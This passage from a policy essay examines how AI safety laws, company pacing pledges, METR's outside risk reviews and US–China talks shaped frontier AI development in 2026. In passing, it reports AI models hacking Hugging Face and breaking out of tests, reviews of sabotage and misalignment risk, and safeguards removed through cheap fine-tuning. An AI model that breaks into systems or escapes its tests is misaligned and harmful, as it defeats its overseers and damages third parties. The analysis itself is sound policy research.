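OpenAI's slowdown has the closest link to a safety law. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety plan. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited an incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. By November,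 customers could use a version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

SB 53 could have influenced the decision, because California can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework. But the law was already in force in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards its framework requires at that level (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). If the allegation is right, the threat of a fine did not prevent that violation. By August, OpenAI's models had hacked another company, which could explain the change. Another possible explanation is that Astra may have been more dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex.

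Anthropic may have had several motives for its delay in November. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but it quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treating the postponed releases as a separate step. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay and that it could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

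In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind would cut the chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 per cent for one of three evenly matched developers. Anthropic accepted that delay without any assurance that its rivals would wait too, which developers in the model would rarely do.

The effective delay is probably shorter. If Anthropic's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late has about 17 per cent more computing power. A run that would have taken 13 weeks would finish about four weeks late instead of six. Smaller research projects also continue during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), an automated news summary. It cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring.

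Anthropic also had something to gain from the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news, at a time when it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, so it could afford to wait. Amodei says openly that he expects a reward for caution, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible companies attract better staff and that rivals then copy them. The safety reasons may still have been real, but one company's delay, announced when it had plenty of cash, is a poor guide to what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

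Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. If all development stopped during the wait, it would add about a sixth to the 12 weeks between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Unlike a wait before release, this one limits the speed of development, so it resembles the speed limits in the race models. But it applies only to Anthropic, and CyberScoop describes it as an experiment.

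By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already reported slowing reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). They slowed down within weeks of each other, which resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does, but each could have acted independently because both had just had models break out of tests. Pacing also depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' claims about safety are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove.

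### Promises to pause

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety plan legally binding, so the law's effect on development speed depends on what the developer commits to in that plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law essentially requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not break it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

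Under this clause, OpenAI's level of care could fall towards that of its least careful rival, much as the most reckless player in Polborn's model determines the danger for everyone. Using the clause would not break SB 53, because the law tells a developer to follow its own framework and the exception is part of that framework. A common rule would remove the excuse by holding the rival to the same safeguards.

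In August, OpenAI slowed Astra even though Anthropic was still releasing new models, including Mythos 5.1 two weeks later. This was the opposite of what the clause permits, but it was a single decision and followed a serious embarrassment.

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the third version drops the commitment to slow or stop alone when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

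Calvin also criticises the "frontier compliance framework", a separate document that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. He says it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If so, the state can fine Anthropic for breaking the weaker document, while the stronger one remains voluntary.

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises, but not for making none, gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic's two documents fit that pattern, but one company is not enough to establish it, and a firm could also prefer a short legal document because lawyers like clear obligations. Companies' written promises have also been a poor guide to their behaviour. Anthropic delayed its next model after giving up its commitment to pause, and OpenAI allegedly ignored its framework in February and invoked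 it in August.

### What outside reviews changed

Anthropic began publishing detailed reports on the risk from its models before SB 53 applied. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for its own policy, with an outside review by METR. The law therefore did not start the practice, though it may make the reports harder to abandon. Other companies have also taken part in outside reviews. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in METR's pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

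The reviews have found errors. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The claim rested partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim if it had only that evidence, but accepted it because METR's own tests had since shown that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had reported otherwise. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

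That review appeared three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. METR received another Anthropic report on the model, about sabotage risk, on 3 March, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The model had then been on sale for about four weeks. Reviews done after a release can improve the next report but cannot delay that release.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This serious lapse spanned the first eight months of the EU duties and the first three of SB 53. Anthropic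 reported it voluntarily, but neither law had prevented it or brought it to light sooner.

In October, three reviewers for METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm rather than because the safeguards were good (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

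From 15 October, Anthropic expanded METR's access, giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish about risk, but it can remove confidential information.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster. In Gan's model, publishing capability findings slows the race because it leaves nobody with a private lead. A developer that expects to keep its lead therefore has an interest in withholding those findings.

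With the new access, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A government could not easily enforce such a threshold, since Anthropic sets it. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

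So far the reviews have led to corrections, more cautious ratings and better access. Anthropic has not said that a review made it postpone a model, but the autumn delays came in the same weeks as the harshest findings, so the reviews may have influenced them.

### Enforcement

California's case against OpenAI is the largest state action so far. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November he sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). He also accused OpenAI in the suit of making deceptive claims about safety (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

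A state can sue over deception or a public nuisance without a frontier AI law. Florida, which has no such law, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices over ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The California case is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 has changed the legal risks developers face. SB 53 could still help prosecutors by making companies publish safety claims that a court can compare with their conduct.

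SB 53's penalties are small, and only the Attorney General can sue for them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A hundred violations at the $1 million maximum would cost $100 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. Researchers will also learn little from the incidents that developers report to the state. The first summaries, due in 2027, will be anonymous and combined, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains, so nobody will be able to use them to compare developers. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so they have no enforcement record.

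The European Commission has stronger powers but has had little time to use them. The AI Act allowed it to fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, whose prospectus reports revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be about $490 million, nearly 500 times California's maximum for one violation. During the first year, a developer that ignored its duties risked little more than its reputation and later trouble with the regulator, so a lack of change in that year would not show that fines are ineffective.

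### Did the White House Accord change anything?

The six companies signed the accord on 29 September. It is one page long and has a deliberately light touch, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and it does not address the timing of releases. The same day, OpenAI launched a set of products designed to make its AI act more independently.

The accord came too late to have had much influence. OpenAI had already slowed down in August. By 25 September, when Cotra linked to his essay, Amodei had called for a slower pace and promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic's later delay is consistent with the essay, and Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to those his company had already promised. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

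The accord may have a slower effect. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies had begun work on adopting it by early October. Investigations by California and the Federal Trade Commission were growing at the same time. If a signatory hires an outside auditor next year, it will be hard to tell whether the reason was the accord, the investigations or the Illinois law, which requires audits from 2028.

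### How many developers remain

None of the leading American developers has left the frontier since the laws began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were the main ones in August 2025, and all five signed the accord in September 2026. METR's pilot assessment covered four companies, not including xAI. CSIS reports that the federal testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, a list that omits Meta. These lists show who takes part in safety arrangements, not who has the best models, so they give only a rough count of leading developers. They also leave out Chinese developers.

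The absence of exits is unsurprising, because cost estimates put compliance at a tiny share of these companies' budgets. It is weak evidence about whether the laws deterred newcomers, since a company that decided against building a frontier model would not appear on any list. In cement and medical devices, expensive rules mainly kept newcomers out. In AI, the cost of training would have discouraged most of them anyway.

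A developer could also stay in the field but avoid the rules by training a model with slightly less compute than the threshold. Ewens and colleagues found listed companies avoiding rules in a similar way by looking for clusters just below a limit. Applying the same test to AI would require knowing the training compute of dozens of models, which developers rarely publish.

Large developers have little incentive to stay below the threshold for now, because SB 53 places only a small burden on them and a smaller training run could make them lose their place at the frontier. Heavier duties or more efficient training methods could change that. According to Singer and colleagues, the state is still deciding which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. A developer near the threshold therefore does not yet know exactly what it would gain by staying under it.

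## Whether AI development has moved outside the rules

All the leading American developers were still at the frontier in late 2026, but development can move outside the rules without any company closing. Some customers have switched to Chinese models, some developers have built training sites elsewhere, and some companies have kept products out of markets with strict rules. Most of this began before the first frontier safety laws took effect.

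### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems vary widely. Abiri (2025) reported in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that it fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, later put it at 10 to 15 per cent on average over a year, then at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

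These numbers almost certainly come from different measures, so they do not form a single trend. Benchmark gaps also shrink as the best models approach a perfect score. An estimate in months is easier to interpret, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports one from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Comparisons of public models understate the American lead because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

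If safety laws had caused the gap to narrow, American developers should have slowed down first. But Anthropic's releases came faster after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI did not slow its work until August, after the gap had reached 6 per cent. A federal export-control directive may have affected the June figure. It forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market that month, so a ranking of available models would have shown a smaller gap.

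The narrowing is surprising given how few chips China has. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put the United States' share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Gan assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. If so, China, with a fifth of America's chips, would progress at about 45 per cent of the American speed, and the gap should grow. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes the narrowing to more efficient methods. Chinese developers may also be using distillation, which means training their models to imitate stronger American ones.

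### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers are now the usual choice for people who want a model they can download and alter, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), which gives no market share. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16 per cent. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it.

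The Manhattan Institute attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to price and does not blame safety rules, though as a conservative think tank it has no evident reason to play down the costs of regulation. Many cloud companies can host the same published Chinese model, so they compete to serve it cheaply. American companies release open models too irregularly for users to plan around them, and they withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

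This shift matters for safety because American government testers found the Chinese models much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. But Amazon and Microsoft can host Chinese models on their own servers, where American law can reach the host but not the developer.

Most frontier rules would not cover this use. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that none of the main compute thresholds imposes a duty on running a model. A model can make up for less training by attempting a problem repeatedly. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it uses much more computation per question. A developer could therefore stay below California's threshold and still sell a very capable system.

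Gomes argues that limits on open-weight models would push people towards unapproved tools and foreign suppliers. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees used AI tools their employer had banned. This is much weaker evidence about how people would respond to a national law on publishing models. Gomes also notes that researchers removed a model's safeguards through OpenAI's paid service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. A ban on publishing models would therefore close only one route to a model without safeguards.

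### Where companies build training sites

The largest new American sites are mostly in states without a frontier safety law. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Tennessee, OpenAI's main Stargate site is in Texas, Meta is building in Louisiana and Anthropic uses an Amazon site in Indiana. Work on all four began before California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Building outside California would not by itself exempt a company from that law, which defines a frontier developer by how much compute it uses, regardless of where the compute is.

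Cheap power, land and tax breaks explain these locations better, and they also explain some foreign sites. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with Emirati money and the support of the US and Emirati governments. In China, several local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips.

A developer that wanted to leave would have few places to go. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of the locations, and the rest of the world had 52.

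Chip controls are the clearest case of a rule causing training to move. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have rented them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted to restrict that access as well, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Smugglers have also evaded the controls. One network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, Gomes reports. That equals only about a day and a half of Anthropic's recent spending on compute, but other networks probably escaped detection.

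### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited for several AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following March. Apple blamed the delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta barred European companies and residents, in its licence, from using its open-weight models that process images. It called European regulation unpredictable, and its dispute with regulators was largely about training on personal data.

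All of these decisions came before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and they concerned privacy and competition laws. They show that companies will withhold a product from a large market, but they are not evidence about safety rules. Companies can also exaggerate a law's effect to pressure regulators, or launch first where they have the most customers.

Withholding a product from the EU does not always take it outside the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU and to systems whose output people use there. The paper lists other ways to follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A company might put a person at the end of an automated process so that the system no longer counts as autonomous, or claim an exemption for research or open-source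 software.

Companies have an incentive to avoid the Act. Yew and colleagues cite one estimate that it costs an affected AI project up to 17 per cent of its development spending. But they found little documented avoidance by mid-2025 and relied mostly on examples from other fields. In one, Chrysler imported a car as a passenger vehicle to save tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under environmental rules.

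A late launch in Europe also does little to slow the race. The developer has already trained the model and keeps using and selling it elsewhere while Europeans wait.

### China's own rules

China regulates the public release of AI models more strictly than any American state. Its Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice, registration works like a licence, because the regulator tests models and can turn them down.

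A 2024 technical standard describes the tests companies must run. A company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

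| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, largest models | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials approve a public release? | No | No | In practice, yes |
| Main concern | Catastrophic harm | Large-scale risks to health, safety and rights | Political and illegal content |
| Does it cover a model used only inside the company? | Yes, in part | Probably, but the details are unclear | No |

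Nobody has published a good estimate of what these rules cost Chinese developers. An employee of one company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review for unclear reasons and that the process took months. The system did not limit the market to a few firms, since 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. But it did affect who could compete, because a company that builds a service on someone else's model must choose a registered one, which helps keep American models out of Chinese products.

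The measures exempt research and any service not offered to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and publish it for foreign users without waiting for approval. China also has a non-binding national framework, updated in 2025, that discusses loss of human control over AI.

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap while operating under a release licence for three years. They might have advanced faster without it, but it has clearly not kept them from competing.

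### The argument that regulation hands China the lead

Many American politicians and companies argue that safety rules would slow the United States while China carried on. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. The strongest version of this argument is that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the more careful country should have it first. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

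Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it.

The argument assumes that a lead will last. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety rules gets only a brief advantage. This reply is persuasive if the rivalry continues indefinitely, but weaker if one moment decides the outcome, as in Gan's model, because a lead of a few months at that moment could matter a great deal.

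It also assumes that rules seriously slow innovation. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from other industries only partly supports that finding. Light duties cost large companies little, but strict approval requirements for medical devices kept many firms out of the market.

Finally, it assumes that going faster makes a country safer. Abiri argues that weaker rules would give adversaries better tools for propaganda and cyberattacks, then put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually lead governments to deploy systems they cannot control. An American rule would reduce the danger from American models but not from Chinese ones. Abiri makes a strong case that both countries would be safer if both regulated, but does not settle what one should do if the other refuses.

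The loss depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American developers together are four months ahead of one Chinese rival. On Gan's figure for the value of an early lead, they have a 57 per cent chance of winning the prize. A one-month delay that China did not share would reduce it to 56 per cent, and a six-month pause to 46 per cent. A yearly audit that delayed nothing would not change it. The American state laws in force or coming into force require no delay, so this argument is weak against them. It is much stronger against a long pause in one country, which in Gan's calculations would also achieve less than a third of what a common rule would.

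### What could limit displacement

When a rule covers every model sold in a market, as the EU's does, a developer cannot escape it by training elsewhere. Such a rule works poorly for open-weight models, since a developer with no European sales has little to lose by ignoring it. Regulators could put duties on the cloud companies that host these models, but not on people who run them on their own computers.

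Chip controls work earlier, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a frontier model. The United States can use them because it dominates the chip supply. They serve more to hold back a rival than to make it careful, and they encourage that rival to develop its own chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies had ordered few, and that Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

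Gomes proposes using chips to enforce safety rules. Special hardware could record large training runs and limit the computing power available to unapproved ones. But older chips lack these features, and every major chip maker would have to adopt them.

Another option is to give people more reason to use models from developers that follow the rules. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly publish capable open models that have passed independent risk tests. This might win back users, but it would also increase the number of powerful models that cannot be recalled.

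Only an agreement between states could bind developers in both countries, and it would need a way to catch cheating. Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring or controlling how people use AI models and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for 15. None of the 20 works well enough against a capable government that wants to hide what it is doing.

### The US–China talks in autumn 2026

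Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In Washington in September, the two governments made more progress, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

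Before the next meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help each country judge its own models, but it would not show either one how fast the other was moving. The incident channel has the same limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals hold back because they can see each other slow down, and occasional accident reports give them much less information about each other's pace.

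The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that the two had also agreed to always involve a human in major military decisions made with AI.

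None of these agreements limits training, sets a safety standard or delays a release, so they do not amount to a common rule. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

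## What companies ask for and what they say they would do

Governments have not agreed on a common rule for the AI race, but the heads of several leading developers now say they want one. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and global standards for frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

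Such statements are easy to make, and a company's interests may shape what it says. A leading developer may talk up the danger of its models to seem powerful or responsible, and a start-up may exaggerate the cost of a law it hopes to weaken. Statements are more informative when a company asks for something that would hurt it, or when its later conduct shows whether it meant what it said.

### Why a leading developer might want regulation

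Companies may seek rules that protect them from competition. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

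Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can gain from a cost it also has to pay, if the cost raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The earlier entry example, in which three firms each earn 106.25 against an entry cost of 100, is a simple version. If a new duty costs every firm 7, the third firm can no longer cover its costs, and the two that remain earn 188.9 each. After paying 107, each keeps 81.9 instead of 6.25.

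A rule that applies to every developer could also free them from pressure they dislike, since in Gan's model a developer loses ground only if it slows down alone. A developer could then sincerely want a law that requires steps it would not take alone.

The kind of rule a company asks for helps show whether it wants protection from competitors or relief from the race. A firm seeking protection should favour fixed duties such as audits, and want them to apply to small companies, because they hardly affect it but burden smaller rivals. It should resist liability for harm and limits on speed or compute, which would burden the largest developers most. A firm that wants relief from the race should ask for limits on speed that bind its rivals too.

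The test can mislead. A leading company might welcome a limit on the pace of AI development that kept its rivals behind it, and any company might oppose liability simply because it is expensive.

### Anthropic's essays and its leaked bill

Anthropic's chief executive has done better on this test in public than his company did in private. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic adopted the first proposal at once, but Amodei made the limits depend on coordination, which he said would give time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

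A company tired of racing would make this request, but it would also suit a company that was ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

In November Amodei outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its main parts:

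- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training as well as releases.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.

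Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. A firm seeking protection can be expected to oppose such a rule. The wait might also mostly affect the leader, since a rival that was only catching up would not be producing a model more capable than existing ones.

Anthropic itself waits 14 days. Gan's figure for the value of an early lead implies that if a developer level with two rivals lost 14 days, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to 32.6 per cent. If it lost 90 days, its chance would fall to 28.6 per cent. If all three waited, the chance would stay at 33.3 per cent. These losses are upper limits, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait. The common-rule explanation predicts this gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it asks of everyone.

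In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations of models to escape human control, the waits would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei's first essay said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

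Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, six weeks before the second essay, was much weaker. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators assessing developers could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and let no agency set safety standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

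Cheap audits would not raise rivals' costs much, so the draft fits neither explanation well. It looks more like protection against the government. Hashim connects it to the Trump administration's actions against Anthropic, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. But Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are good.

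Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November essay reverses Anthropic's position on state laws. He now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That change may be sincere, but it came after the backlash and as pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington. A draft that lobbyists give lawmakers in private is better evidence of what a company will accept than an essay is, so the revised bill will be a better guide than the essay or the leaked draft.

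Some of Anthropic's record counts against the idea that it wants to burden small firms. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which uses a revenue threshold to exempt small companies from most of its duties. A firm trying to keep out newcomers would have wanted a lower threshold.

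### OpenAI and the other large companies

OpenAI's requests have changed more often. In May 2023 Altman proposed to US senators that an agency license the most capable models and have the power to withdraw licences. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed California's S.B. 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, and said that regulation should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state laws and rely on a voluntary partnership. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

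| Request | Kind of rule | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on licences, 2023 | Approval before release | Protection or a common rule; a licence keeps out newcomers and can also slow leaders |
| OpenAI on S.B. 1047, 2024 | Opposed liability | Protection, or plain dislike of the cost |
| OpenAI to the White House, 2025 | Fewer binding rules | Neither; it wanted less regulation |
| Anthropic on SB 53, 2025 | Fixed duties, with small firms mostly exempt | Weak evidence either way |
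| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Evaluators and common limits on speed | A common rule |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Light audits, with blocks only by court order | Protection from government |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | A legal wait and power to block training | A common rule |

OpenAI's requests before 2026 were consistent with wanting as little binding regulation as possible. Its tone changed after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Stan, it has since asked the US government to lead a global push for standards on AI systems that improve themselves.

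Other executives' reactions do not show which explanation is right. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Leading companies could back a slowdown because it protects their position or because it frees them from a race. A company that was behind could back it to catch up, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

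Political spending is a slightly better signal than public statements. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. That was a real cost, though Anthropic has recently been spending that much on compute in under five hours.

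### The planned standards body

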